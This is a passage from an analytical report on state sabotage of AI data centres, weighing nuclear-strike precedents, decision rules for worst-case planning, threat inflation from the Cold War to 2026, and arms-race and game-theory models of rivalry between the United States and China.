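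Syria responded differently. Israel destroyed a reactor in the Syrian desert in 2007, and Syria never rebuilt it.

Stuxnet shows that a famous cyberattack may achieve little. Iran replaced roughly 1,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at its Natanz plant in late 2009 and early 2010. International inspectors counted about 4,900 centrifuges enriching uranium in mid-2009 and about 3,800 early the next year. By November 2010 the number was back to about 4,800. Ordinary breakdowns may explain part of the fall, and the stock of enriched uranium kept growing throughout. Jon Lindsay's *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) used the case to argue that such attacks are harder to carry out than most people had thought and add only slightly to a strong state's power.

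Iran went on to install many more centrifuges, though it had planned to expand anyway. Its later decision to enrich uranium to 60%, much closer to the 90% needed for a bomb, looks more like a reaction to sabotage. Iran announced it in April 2021, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel.

That 60% uranium has since limited what bombing could achieve. In June 2025 Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known operating enrichment plants. American intelligence agencies had thought Iran could build a weapon in three to six months. After the strikes they raised this to nine months to a year, a delay of about six months, according to The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say*. The war that began in February 2026 had added no further delay after two months, partly because the American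 strikes concentrated on conventional forces and Iran's leadership.

About 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% may have survived, enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, believes that about half of it was in tunnels at Isfahan. Destroying the plants took away Iran's means of making more, but the stockpile, which took several years to produce, may be intact.

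It is unclear whether Iran has redoubled its effort. Iran denies wanting a bomb, but Iran International's *Tasnim says US targeted civilian boats, denies speedboat were hit* reports that since the June war some people inside the country have suggested reconsidering that position. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* notes that there is little evidence of how much nuclear work is going on.

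The strikes are partly responsible for this ignorance. Before June 2025, IAEA inspectors visited Iranian sites almost daily. They had planned to inspect a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June, the day the bombing started, and they still don't know exactly where it is, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Iran has let inspectors into its Bushehr power station but not the bombed sites, and says that talks on wider inspections can't resume while the American president keeps threatening further attacks. The United States is now offering $20 million for information about the programme. An attack can therefore delay a programme by some months but also make the length of the delay much harder to estimate.

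| Attack | Delay | Did the target try harder? |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Hard to define, since the weapons programme came afterwards | Yes, in secret |
| Syria, 2007 | Apparently permanent | No |
| Iran, Stuxnet, 2009–10 | Less than a year at Natanz | It expanded, but had planned to |
| Iran, June 2025 | About six months | Unknown |
| Iran, 2026 war | None in the first two months | Unknown |

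These cases are few, and they point in different directions. *Attacking the Atom* (2011), by Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann, covers a longer record of attacks on nuclear facilities, going back to the Second World War, and finds that some delayed the target's nuclear program. But most of the attacks happened during wars, when the target was also losing money, people and foreign suppliers for other reasons, so it is hard to say how much of any delay the attacks on nuclear sites caused.

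Iran's nuclear programme is most comparable to AI in what could survive an attack. A model's weights and a laboratory's methods could outlast the data centres, much as Iran's uranium may have outlasted the enrichment plants. Killing experts could remove some of the know-how. David Albright, a former nuclear inspector, says that Israel's assassinations of Iranian scientists have made it less certain that Iran could build a working bomb. But there are more AI researchers, and many of their methods are public.

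AI differs from Iran's nuclear programme in other ways. Iran needs a fixed amount of material for a bomb, so a six-month setback means it gets the same weapon six months later. If a country is racing to build better AI, its rival may advance during the delay. On the other hand, a damaged AI industry can buy better chips every year in an open market, whereas Iran's nuclear programme has to rely on smuggling and its own factories. AI also has no equivalent of the IAEA, so both attacker and victim would know less about what existed before the attack.

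The formulas treat the victim's effort as constant, but Iraq's nuclear effort rose sharply after it was attacked. If an attack adds 12 months of work to a hypothetical project that has 36 months left, and the government then doubles the pace, the project finishes in 24 months, a year earlier than it would have without the attack. An estimate of the setback should therefore include a second figure that allows for the political response.

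### When days count more than months

All of these estimates concern long-term development, where finishing a month late may not matter much. In a crisis, an armed force has to do certain things by a certain day, so an outage that barely slows national AI progress could still make its ships arrive too late.

Suppose an army must send 100 shiploads of equipment to an ally in the first ten days of a crisis. Its AI planning software can organise ten loads a day, and staff working by hand can organise four. If an attack disables the software for the first six days, the army moves only 64 loads by the deadline, and the hundredth load goes out less than four days late. If winning the war requires 80 loads in place by the tenth day, that delay is enough to lose it, though the same outage in a quiet month would only be a nuisance.

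The useful measure is the work left undone at the deadline. This equals the length of the outage multiplied by the difference between the normal pace and the fallback pace, which in the example is 6 × (10 − 4) = 36 loads. If staff practised the manual method until they could organise eight loads a day, the shortfall would drop to 12 loads, even though the software would be no harder to attack.

A planner also has to decide when an outage begins and ends. An integrity attack starts doing harm before anyone notices it, and commanders may wait to use the software again after engineers have repaired it. If the planning system gives wrong answers for three days, takes a day to restore and needs four more days of checks, the army has been without reliable software for eight days. The first three days are the worst because staff send equipment to the wrong ports and later have to bring it back.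 The three to five days of disruption at American ports in the Red Kraken exercise would be only part of the total if planners then distrusted their schedules.

Estimates of repair time are unreliable in the first days after an attack, as Amazon's early forecast for its Gulf sites showed. A commander can't wait for a better estimate, so the army needs to decide in advance how many hours it will give the engineers before it switches to working by hand.

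The choice of measure can reverse a planner's priorities. Losing a frontier training site might set a country's AI development back by months but have no effect on a ten-day war. A small military data centre with a tiny fraction of the country's chips might be the one building the country can't do without during that war.

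## Deciding how far to plan for the worst case

Once a government has estimated how much damage an attack would do, it has to decide how much to spend guarding against it, even though nobody knows how likely the attack is. Planners can use several rules to decide, and these can lead to very different budgets from the same facts.

### Four rules and one table

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack on an important data centre would cost a country 200 units if the site had no special protection. Hardening the site would cost 10 and cut the loss to 40. Building a fortress with a complete underground duplicate of the site would cost 45 and prevent any loss.

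| Choice | Total cost if no attack comes | Total cost if an attack comes | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 200 | 155 |
| Harden | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| Build a fortress | 45 | 45 | 45 |

Regret is how much more a choice cost than the best choice would have, given what happened. If the attack comes, the best choice is the fortress, which costs 45. Doing nothing costs 200, so its regret is 155.

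The most familiar rule is to minimise expected loss. If p is the chance of an attack, the expected loss is 200p for doing nothing and 10 + 40p for hardening, so hardening has the lower expected loss when p is above 10/160, or 6.25%. The fortress has a lower expected loss than hardening only when p is above 87.5%.

A pure worst-case planner ignores p and chooses the option whose largest cost is lowest. The largest costs in the three rows are 200, 50 and 45, so the planner builds the fortress, even if the chance of an attack is one in a million. The fortress costs 35 more in peacetime than the option whose largest cost is 50, and 5 less in an attack.

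A government that wants to minimise its largest possible regret would choose hardening, where that regret is only 10. This rule also ignores p, but it counts both wasted money and damage the government failed to prevent as mistakes, so it leads to extreme choices less often.

Military planners often prefer to plan against a rival's capabilities rather than its intentions. In the strictest version, the planner treats every attack the rival could carry out as certain and every other attack as impossible. The government then builds the fortress only if the rival has the means to attack. This approach at least requires some evidence about the rival. But many states own long-range drones, so a government that planned this way would build many fortresses.

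If the chance of an attack is 2%, the expected loss is 4 for doing nothing, 10.8 for hardening the site and 45 for building the fortress. A planner who minimises expected loss does nothing, one who minimises regret hardens the site, and the other two build the fortress if the rival can attack. Disagreement about worst-case planning is therefore greatest when a capable rival seems unlikely to attack, which is roughly the situation of Western AI capacity in peacetime.

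The 6.25% threshold applies to the whole life of the hardening. If the hardening lasts ten years, a yearly chance of about 0.65% is enough to justify it, and a yearly chance of 2% comes to about 18% over the decade. A planner who compared the yearly 2% with the threshold would wrongly leave the site unhardened.

Nobody can reliably tell whether the yearly chance of a covert attack by a major power is 0.3% or 2%. If the plausible range includes the threshold, minimising regret seems the most sensible way to decide. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a reposted essay on American strategy, recommends a similar approach on a larger scale, warning against relying entirely on one account of how AI will develop and favouring choices that protect the American advantage in several possible futures.

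All four rules take the chance of an attack as given, although the preparations themselves may change it.

### Why a government might plan for the worst

Intentions can change faster than a country can build defences. A new leader or a border incident can turn a tolerable rival into an enemy within weeks, while some American data centres wait years just for a grid connection. Planners therefore need to estimate the chance of an attack in the years when the defences would be ready, and calm relations today are weak evidence about that.

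In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) argue that American officials could foresee many of the forces behind the attacks of September 2001, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. But officials mostly failed to plan for the most challenging forms these events might take, and had to improvise. Chorev and Predd expect AI to bring even greater disruption, and want leaders to prepare for hard choices now, whether or not those leaders believe the more dramatic forecasts.

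Their examples are all crises that happened. A fair test would also include crises that officials feared but that never happened, which people seldom remember. Their advice is also easier to accept for plans than for buildings. Suppose an emergency plan costs 1 to write and rehearse and would reduce the loss from an attack from 200 to 150. The plan is worth having whenever the chance of an attack is above 2%, so a government can sensibly write plans for dangers too unlikely to justify buildings.

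Some losses may be irreversible, which leaves no chance to learn from the mistake. If the undefended loss in the table were 2,000 because the country never caught up, and hardening still limited the damage to 40, hardening would be worthwhile at any chance above about 0.5%. A planner can reach this answer by using the larger number in the expected-loss calculation, without switching to a rule that ignores likelihood. The planner also needs evidence for the larger number. A country whose suppliers keep delivering could regain its old level of compute within a year of losing nine-tenths of it, so the argument about irreversible losses applies better to a long loss of chip supplies, or to a defeat in war, than to most attacks on data centres.

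### Why a government might stop short of it

Worst-case planning has no natural stopping point, because a planner who has dealt with one attack can always imagine another. Suppose a planner lists ten separate attacks, each with a 1% chance and the same costs as in the table. Hardening against all ten costs 100 and saves 16 on average. If the planner lists twenty, hardening costs 200 and saves 32 on average.

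Money spent on hardening a site against attack could instead protect it from ordinary failures. Suppose a power failure has a 20% chance of causing 100 in damage, and a spare transformer costing 10 would cut that damage to 20. The transformer saves 16 on average, whereas hardening the site against an attack with a 2% chance saves 3.2. The transformer might also help after an attack, which is a good reason to start with protections that work against both ordinary failures and attacks.

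It also matters who makes the estimate. Political scientists use "threat inflation" for claims about a danger that go beyond what a disinterested reading of the evidence would support. In a 2004 article on the Iraq War that is now a standard work on the subject, Chaim Kaufmann argued that the American government's control of secret intelligence and its authority in foreign policy made it hard for the press and the opposition to correct its exaggerations.

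Analysts can inflate a threat estimate without lying. If they expect blame for a missed attack but none for an unnecessary defence, they will tend to choose the higher of two reasonable figures. Small exaggerations compound because the figures are multiplied together. If the best estimates are a 20% chance of an attempt, a 40% chance of success and damage of 40, the expected loss is 3.2. An analyst who raises each figure by half to be safe gets 10.8, more than three times as much.

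### Bombers, missiles and Team B

The best-documented errors of this kind come from the Cold War. In the mid-1950s many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in jet bombers. An air display in 1955 had made the Soviet fleet look larger than it was. On one account, American analysts then counted the bombers in photographs of a single airbase in 1956 and scaled up the figure to cover other bases, but the entire fleet was at that one base. The US Air Force expanded its fleet to more than 2,500 bombers. By 1960, reconnaissance flights had shown that the "bomber gap" didn't exist.

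Fear of a "missile gap" followed. The CIA's internal history *Closing the Missile Gap* (1975) describes how concern in Congress and the White House led in late 1959 to three major estimates of the Soviet intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) programme. The table compares forecasts with what American intelligence later concluded.

| Date | Official forecast of 1959 | Air Force intelligence chief's view in September 1961 | Later official conclusion |
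|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 missiles on launchers | – | No more than 4 launchers |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 missiles on launchers | About 50 launchers | No more than 4 launchers |
| Mid-1963 | – | About 250 launchers | – |
| Mid-1964 | – | – | 205–235 launchers (forecast) |

The conclusions in the last column come from a later estimate published by the State Department, which found that the Soviet Union had deployed its first-generation ICBM on only four launchers, at one complex. The 1959 forecast for mid-1961 was therefore at least 35 times too high. The CIA history still credits the 1959 estimates with giving a realistic date for the first deployment and with counting launchers, which matter more than spare missiles. That is fair, but a government deciding how many missiles to build also needed an accurate number.

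Another estimate, in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, suggests that the Soviet force was so small because Soviet leaders chose to deploy only a few of the cumbersome early missiles and press on with a smaller, better one. If so, the Soviet Union might have been able to build something closer to the feared force but chose not to, and planning strictly against its capabilities would have led to the same mistake.

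Evidence against the missile gap appeared well before the official view changed. In April 1960, a group of analysts from the armed forces and intelligence agencies reported that the test range at Tyuratam was the only operational Soviet ICBM site. According to CIA's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, President Kennedy, who had campaigned on the missile gap, received estimates in 1961 showing that it was a myth. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) attributes part of the confusion to Soviet propaganda, which had cultivated an image of great strength. Soviet efforts to look dangerous therefore helped start both the bomber and the missile scares.

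The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented from that 1961 estimate. His service operated ICBMs and had an obvious interest in a high figure, and his number for 1961 was at least 12 times too large. But his forecast of 250 launchers for mid-1963 was not far above the later forecast of 205–235 for mid-1964, so he was only about a year early on the force's growth. A government choosing defences that would take several years to build could not have dismissed him altogether.

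In the 1970s critics complained that the CIA had overcorrected. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter accused it in 1974 of chronically underestimating Soviet forces, and several of its earlier estimates had indeed been badly wrong. In May 1976 President Ford started an exercise in which a group of outside experts, Team B, reviewed the secret evidence alongside the CIA's analysts.

Team B argued that the CIA had counted weapons and neglected Soviet intentions, which Team B thought were aggressive. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 of the new Backfire bombers by early 1984, when it had about 235. Team B found no evidence of a new Soviet method of detecting submarines without listening for them, but suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one anyway. By that reasoning, the threat looks worse whether or not a search finds anything. A competing team is a good way to test an estimate,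 but the organisers had picked experts known for a darker view of the Soviet threat, so Team B could correct only underestimates of it.

### The opposite mistake in 1973

In autumn 1973, Israeli military intelligence saw Egyptian and Syrian forces massing near the front lines. Its analysts thought Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft and missiles that could strike deep into Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. They rated war unlikely until almost the last moment before both countries attacked on 6 October. Egypt wanted to seize a strip of land across the Suez Canal and restart diplomacy on better terms, which it could attempt without the long-range weapons.

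A planner who looked only at Egypt's capabilities would have done better in October 1973. But Egypt had massed troops for exercises before, and an alert that spring had ended without a war, which made the October warning harder to believe. Israel's army consists mostly of reservists, so mobilising for every Egyptian exercise would have repeatedly taken workers away from farms and factories.

The missile gap and the 1973 war are famous because the mistakes were large, so they can't show how often governments overestimate or underestimate threats. But they suggest that checking a specific assumption can matter more than which decision rule a government uses. American analysts needed to know where the Soviet launchers were, and Israeli analysts needed to ask what Egypt could gain with the weapons it already had.

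### Do foreign powers drive opposition to American data centres?

In 2026 American officials and investors began to claim that foreign governments, especially China's, were behind local opposition to new data centres. A hostile state that could covertly stop a rival from building data centres would achieve much of what a saboteur wants without damaging anything.

US Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the opposition was "not organic and local" and that some of it was foreign "dark money", according to *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), an NPR story republished by KERA News. Kevin O'Leary, the lead investor in a huge planned data centre in Utah, claimed to have "irrefutable" evidence that protest organisers were working for China. He spoke of hundreds of millions of dollars, but his team could point only to tens of thousands in possibly foreign funding. Richards (2026) reports in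 *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* that O'Leary later said he had no evidence and that he now faces a defamation suit.

Republican leaders of a House committee asked the FBI in June for a briefing on foreign influence campaigns. The Lion's *Congress, big wig investors have new theory* reported that federal agencies had reached no verified conclusion by then and that the FBI would not confirm or deny an investigation. According to a column in the Hindustan Times, President Trump has since said that China "could not be happier" with the movement against data centres, and his commerce secretary has dismissed worries about water as enemy propaganda.

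The best direct evidence is in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). The company banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One group posed as ordinary Americans and produced comments and cartoons about data centres driving up electricity bills. Its operators probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. The other group mostly attacked American tariffs and technology policy. Most of the posts attracted little or no response, and one OpenAI investigator mentioned posts with about three views. OpenAI put the activity in the lowest category of a scale for influence operations.

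In August the social network X said it had identified 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which about 200 were posting on AI and energy. Walker (2026) reported this under the headline *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, which is much stronger than the figures support, since 200 accounts are 0.1% of the total. The security company Alethea separately found Russian, Chinese and Iranian media spreading criticism of data centres. Richards points out that most of this material repeated accurate American journalism. Alethea told him that it had not tried to measure the effect.

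FDD's *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026) argues that some countries will use deception to stop their rivals from building AI infrastructure. Such deception has a precedent in 2022, when, according to OpenAI, a Chinese network of fake accounts attacked an Australian company's plan for a rare-earths plant in Texas. China also has a plausible motive, since it would gain from slower American construction.

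There is much less evidence that foreign campaigns have changed anything. Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, reviews the main reports and finds mostly ineffective bot farms, critical coverage in Chinese state media, and a billionaire sympathetic to Beijing who funds fringe activist groups in the United States. Those groups, along with many angry residents, have helped block data centres in one or two places. This is the most concrete lead, but a donor's sympathies don't show that Beijing directs the groups. A House committee is investigating the network of the businessman Neville Roy Singham, but its inquiry concerns Chinese influence in general. Two of the network's nonprofits refused to hand over financial records in October, according to The Tribune's *Neville Roy Singham linked non-profits reject US Congress diktat*.

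Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that his team hadn't found much evidence of foreign influence in the opposition to data centres. He couldn't rule out secret payments to influencers, but thought the opponents were real people who didn't need encouragement. Experts who spoke to Semafor for *China has a growing role in US tech discourse* also found it far-fetched that foreigners had started the opposition, and thought Chinese media were exploiting existing divisions.

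The opposition is also far too large for a few hundred obscure accounts to explain. In an August 2025 Heatmap poll that Masley cites, registered voters were evenly split on having a data centre nearby. By May 2026, 71% were against. In November, voters approved restrictions in 44 of 45 local referendums, according to FOX 32 Chicago's *Data centers become a political flashpoint after midterms*.

Many of the people who blame China for opposition to data centres would benefit if others believed them. NPR found that many of them have investments in AI. The Republican Party also had an electoral reason, since its Senate campaign committee warned technology companies in August that data centres were costing it votes. TechRadar's *Fox News’ pro-data center coverage explodes 420% following GOP warning* (2026) reports that claims in favour of data centres on Fox News rose from 39 to 203 over the next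 two weeks. About 43% of the claims blamed the opposition on bad actors such as left-wing activists or the Chinese government. The count comes from Media Matters, a liberal watchdog that has its own dispute with Fox.

Some of the most useful evidence comes from people who had reasons to want a different conclusion. OpenAI needs data centres and would gain sympathy as the victim of a successful Chinese campaign, so its statement that the campaign failed is fairly credible. Masley has spent much of his time rebutting complaints about data centres' water use, yet he rejects an explanation that would discredit the people complaining.

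In a threat model, China would score high on capability and moderate on intent, but the entry for consequences would be almost empty. Walker reports that the House committee's letter cited an estimate that opposition campaigns had delayed or obstructed $45.8 billion in projects in Virginia alone. That figure covers all opposition, while the foreign damage is only the part that would not have happened without foreign help. Nobody has measured that part, but if it were 1%, an invented and probably generous share, it would be $458 million.

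Removing fake accounts takes little effort and is worth doing even if the accounts persuade nobody. But a government that blamed Beijing for the whole movement would fail to address residents' worries about their electricity bills and water. If investigators traced money from a Chinese agency to a group that decided a close vote, that would justify a much higher estimate of Beijing's influence.

### Signs that an estimate has become inflated

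| Sign | Example | What a planner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts record what a rival could build as what it will build | The missile forecasts of 1959 | List what they have observed separately from what is possible |
| A failed search raises the estimate | Team B and the submarine detector | Write down beforehand which findings would lower it |
| Every figure includes its own safety margin | The expected loss that grew from 3.2 to 10.8 | Use best guesses throughout and add one margin at the end |
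| The whole cost of a problem counts as the rival's doing | The $45.8 billion in Virginia | Estimate what would have happened without the rival |
| The people making the claim gain from a high figure | The Air Force in 1961, investors in 2026 | Ask for a second estimate from people with the opposite interest |
| Politicians sound more certain than the investigators they cite | Claims that relied on OpenAI's findings | Read the original report |

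None of these signs proves that an estimate is wrong. The Air Force's intelligence chief had an interest in a high number and was still nearly right about how the Soviet force later grew. Anyone who lists findings that would lower an estimate should also list findings that would raise it. In 1973, Israeli analysts saw that the Egyptian army had massed but explained it as another exercise.

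## How a rival reads the preparations, and when an arms race follows

A government that acts on an inflated estimate of the threat can waste money and also mislead its rival. The rival sees new defences, new secrecy or new cyber units and has to guess what they are for, and a wrong guess could lead it to launch the attack the government was preparing for. A threat model should therefore also record how each preparation will look from abroad.

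### Jervis's two questions

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account of the security dilemma in "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" (1978). He argued that its severity depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

| | Rivals can tell defence from attack | Rivals can't tell |
|---|---|---|
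| **Defence has the advantage** | Very stable, since states can protect themselves without alarming anyone | Some alarm, but neither side gains much by attacking |
| **Attack has the advantage** | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, though defending themselves costs a lot | Most dangerous, because every precaution looks like a threat |

Jervis measured the advantage by comparing the cost of an attack with the cost of defending against it, and by asking whether a state does better to strike first or to wait.

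For sabotage of AI, these two measures give different results. Attack is much cheaper than defence, since a drone can disable a data centre worth thousands of times as much. But striking first gives the attacker little protection, because destroying a training site leaves the rival's missiles and hackers able to retaliate the next day. Israel's first strike in 1967, by contrast, destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground, so those aircraft could not hit back. The incentive to strike first would grow if armed forces came to need the same data centres to retaliate.

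For AI, the answer to Jervis's other question is unfavorable. In her chapter for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps points out that AI has no equivalent of a missile count. Much of a country's progress is in datasets, private code and computing clusters, which outsiders can't easily assess. She writes that states assume the worst when they can't tell what a new capability is for.

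### Five preparations seen from the other side

| Preparation | Does it help a state attack? | Can a rival see what it is for? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening | Not directly | Usually, since walls and air defences are visible |
| Secrecy | It can hide an attack as well as a target | No |
| Dispersal | Indirectly, because retaliation would do less damage | Partly, since new buildings are visible but the reasons for them aren't |
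| Offensive cyber access | Yes | No |
| Government control of laboratories | Possibly, by putting the best models in military hands | Seldom |

Hardening looks like the most innocent preparation, and for a bank's servers it probably is. But if a rival believes that a site training frontier models will produce a decisive weapon, hardening the site takes away the rival's last means of preventing that. Missile shields alarm nuclear states for the same reason, although a shield can't hurt anyone by itself. One way to reduce the alarm is to harden for reasons unrelated to winning. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient without trying either to win the race or to slow it. A rival would find this more believable if the government protected power supplies and hospitals as well as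 its most advanced laboratory.

Secrecy makes targets harder to find, but it also hides facts that would reassure a rival. From outside, a laboratory that has been stuck for a year looks the same as one about to succeed. How a rival reads dispersal depends largely on timing. Companies that spread their data centres over a decade to be near customers will worry nobody, but a sudden move of chips and staff during a crisis would look like preparation for war.

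Offensive cyber access belongs in the most dangerous category of Jervis's table. A government may want a foothold in its rival's power grid only so that it can retaliate, but the rival would find the same code if the government were planning a first strike. Access can also be lost if the rival replaces the equipment or discovers the intruder, which tempts the government to use it while it still can. American officials had good reason to assume the worst when they found Volt Typhoon in their water systems, and Chinese officials would too if they found an American equivalent.

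Government control of laboratories is the least studied of the five. In March 2026, after reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI, China's Defence Ministry said it opposed exploiting a lead in AI to pursue "absolute military dominance", according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*. American officials could describe the same demand as a customer's ordinary wish to decide how it uses what it buys. Government control could also calm a rival, because a government that controls its laboratories can at least promise restraint on their behalf. Kreps warns that private developers follow their own timetables, so a company's competitive move could set off an escalation that no government intended.

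### Is the rival frightened or ambitious?

Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) describes two theories of how states become enemies. In the spiral model, both states mainly want to be safe. Each arms out of fear and, knowing that its own weapons are for defense, takes the other's as proof of hostility. In the deterrence model, one state wants to gain at the other's expense and looks for weakness. Concessions encourage it, so the other state keeps the peace by standing firm.

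The two models lead to opposite advice. Threatening a frightened rival makes an attack more likely, and so does giving way to an ambitious one. The usual example of the second mistake is the Munich agreement of 1938, after which Hitler took the rest of Czechoslovakia within six months.

Some kinds of evidence can help to separate them.

| What to look for | If the rival is frightened | If the rival is ambitious |
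|---|---|---|
| Its response to a costly act of restraint | It relaxes, perhaps slowly | It asks for more |
| Its response to a build-up | It builds too, and its statements become more fearful | It lowers its demands |
| The preparations it chooses | It protects its own AI, even when attacking would be cheaper | It spends mainly on reaching the other side's |
| What it does with a cheap, safe chance to gain | It lets the chance pass | It takes the chance |
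| Private records, if spies obtain them | They discuss the danger of being attacked | They discuss opportunities |

None of these tests is conclusive. A frightened government may suspect that restraint is a trick, and an ambitious one may behave well for a year to lull its opponent. An ambitious government may also respond to a build-up by building more. The last row gives the best evidence, but governments seldom have it until archives open decades later.

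Many states are both frightened and ambitious. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders pressed the West to leave Berlin, which supports the deterrence model. Their boasts about missiles helped cause the missile-gap scare, and the United States responded by building far more missiles than the Soviet Union had. In 1962 the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba, partly to make up the difference, as the spiral model would predict.

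A government that can't tell which model applies can try small steps of restraint that would do it little harm if they failed. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr offers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. It matters that the restraint is mutual, because one-sided restraint would be unwise if the rival turned out to be ambitious.

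### How exaggeration feeds a race

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker who served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, tried to describe arms races mathematically. In the simplest version of his equations, two identical states each change their stock of arms every year by

**k × (rival's arms) − a × (own arms) + g**

- **k** is how strongly a state reacts to its rival's arms
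- **a** is how strongly the cost of its own arms holds it back
- **g** is the grievance or ambition that would make it arm even against an unarmed rival

The race settles when the yearly change is zero. If both states have x arms at that point, then kx − ax + g = 0, so x = g / (a − k). With a = 1, k = 0.5 and g = 10, each state settles at 10 / 0.5 = 20 arms.

Now suppose each state overestimates the other's arms by 60%. Each then reacts to 1.6 times its rival's real arms, so k is effectively 0.8.

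| What each state believes | k in effect | Where the race settles |
|---|---|---|
| Both see the other accurately | 0.5 | 20 each |
| Both overrate the other by 60% | 0.8 | 50 each |
| One doubles the other's strength, the other sees accurately | 1.0 and 0.5 | 40 for the state that exaggerates, 30 for the other |
| Both double the other's strength | 1.0 | Never, because each adds 10 a year indefinitely |

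If each state overestimates the other's weapons by 60%, the final level rises by 150%, because each reacts to real weapons that the other built because of its own overestimate. Even a state with perfect intelligence ends up with 30 instead of 20 if its rival overestimates its weapons, so it has an interest in correcting the rival's error.

The error also becomes hard to detect. Suppose the two states each have 20 when they begin to overrate each other, and each believes the other has 32. Five years later both actually have about 40, and an analyst who checked the old estimate would conclude that it had been too low.

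The model also gives a rough estimate of how far better relations could offset these overestimates. If both sides kept overrating each other by 60%, reducing g from 10 to 4 could still return them to 20. That might be easier than persuading two intelligence services to change their methods.

Richardson knew that the equations left a lot out, and called them a description of what people would do if they did not stop to think. He tested them on the military budgets of the two European alliances between 1909 and 1913. The yearly increases fell almost exactly on a straight line, but there were only four increases to plot. The equations fit the Cold War less well. The United States stopped at 1,054 intercontinental missiles in 1967 and held that number while the Soviet Union built up to about 1,600.

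AI is even harder to fit into the model because it is unclear what would count as "arms". Most AI chips are for business, so a country would buy many of them even without a rival. The two sides also differ, and experts at a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) warned against treating competition between the United States and China as a simple or symmetric race. The equations are more useful for sabotage, where "arms" could mean footholds in the other side's networks. A government that finds three footholds in its own networks and assumes there are thirty may try to gain thirty in its rival's.

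### Do arms races lead to war?

Richardson's equations predict stocks of weapons but not whether anyone will use them. Political scientists have looked for an answer in the historical record, with mixed results.

Michael Wallace (1979) studied 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes that came during an arms race, but only 3 of the other 71. Critics objected that he had counted each pair of countries in the two world wars as a separate case, which made a few wars look like a pattern. Paul Diehl (1983) counted each war once and used a different measure of arms races. He found that only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up ended in war, and that 10 of the 13 wars in his data had no such build-up before them.

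Later work has mostly found some connection between arms races and war, though a weaker one since the arrival of nuclear weapons. But states also arm because they expect a war, so the two would often appear together even if arms races did not make war more likely. The best-known case is ambiguous too. Britain and Germany raced to build battleships before 1914, but by 1912 Germany was moving money back to its army, and the war started over Serbia.

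This record gives a planner little reason to think that competition in AI will by itself cause a war. The more specific danger is an arms race that one side expects to lose permanently, because that expectation gives it a motive for a preventive attack.

### Root's game of mutual sabotage

Richardson's states react without thinking, but the result can be just as bad when states calculate, as game theory assumes they do. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, models the United States and China as players who choose between cooperation and sabotage. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by choosing sabotage regardless of what the other does, although both would be better off if neither did.

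Some invented payoffs show how this works. The first number in each cell is A's gain and the second is B's.

| | B refrains | B sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A sabotages** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B refrains, A gets 5 by sabotaging and 3 by refraining. If B sabotages, A gets 1 by sabotaging and 0 by refraining. A therefore sabotages in either case. B reasons the same way, so each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both refrained.

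Repeating a prisoner's dilemma often makes cooperation possible. Suppose the two sides never cooperate again once either sabotages the other. If A sabotages, it gains 2 in that round and loses 2 in every later round, so it should refrain if it expects more than one later round. Yet Root finds that repetition makes the rivalry worse, as do the chance of pre-emptive strikes and the arrival of "wonder weapons" based on AGI. A likely reason is that each round of a race affects the next, so a player that gains a big enough lead in one round may have nothing to fear from retaliation in the next. Covert sabotage further weakens the threat of retaliation, because the victim may not know it was sabotaged.

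Root extends the game to include risks that would hurt both countries, such as misuse of AI, the spread of dangerous models, or AI that its makers can't control, and finds that these could instead make cooperation possible. In the table above, suppose that any sabotage raises such risks enough to lower each player's payoff by 3. Sabotaging a partner who refrains then yields only 2, less than the 3 from mutual restraint. But a player who expects sabotage still does better to sabotage too, getting −2 rather than −3. Mutual restraint and mutual sabotage are now both stable, and which one results depends on what the players expect of each other. Reassurance is therefore much more useful than in the original game, where a player gained by sabotaging even a partner it trusted to refrain.

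The result depends on the payoffs, which nobody has measured. The public record shows no campaign of mutual sabotage against AI between the United States and China. Such a campaign could be secret, but the real payoffs may also favor restraint more than those of a prisoner's dilemma. China gains from copying American models, and both countries have a great deal to lose from retaliation.

### Would a faster race be safer?

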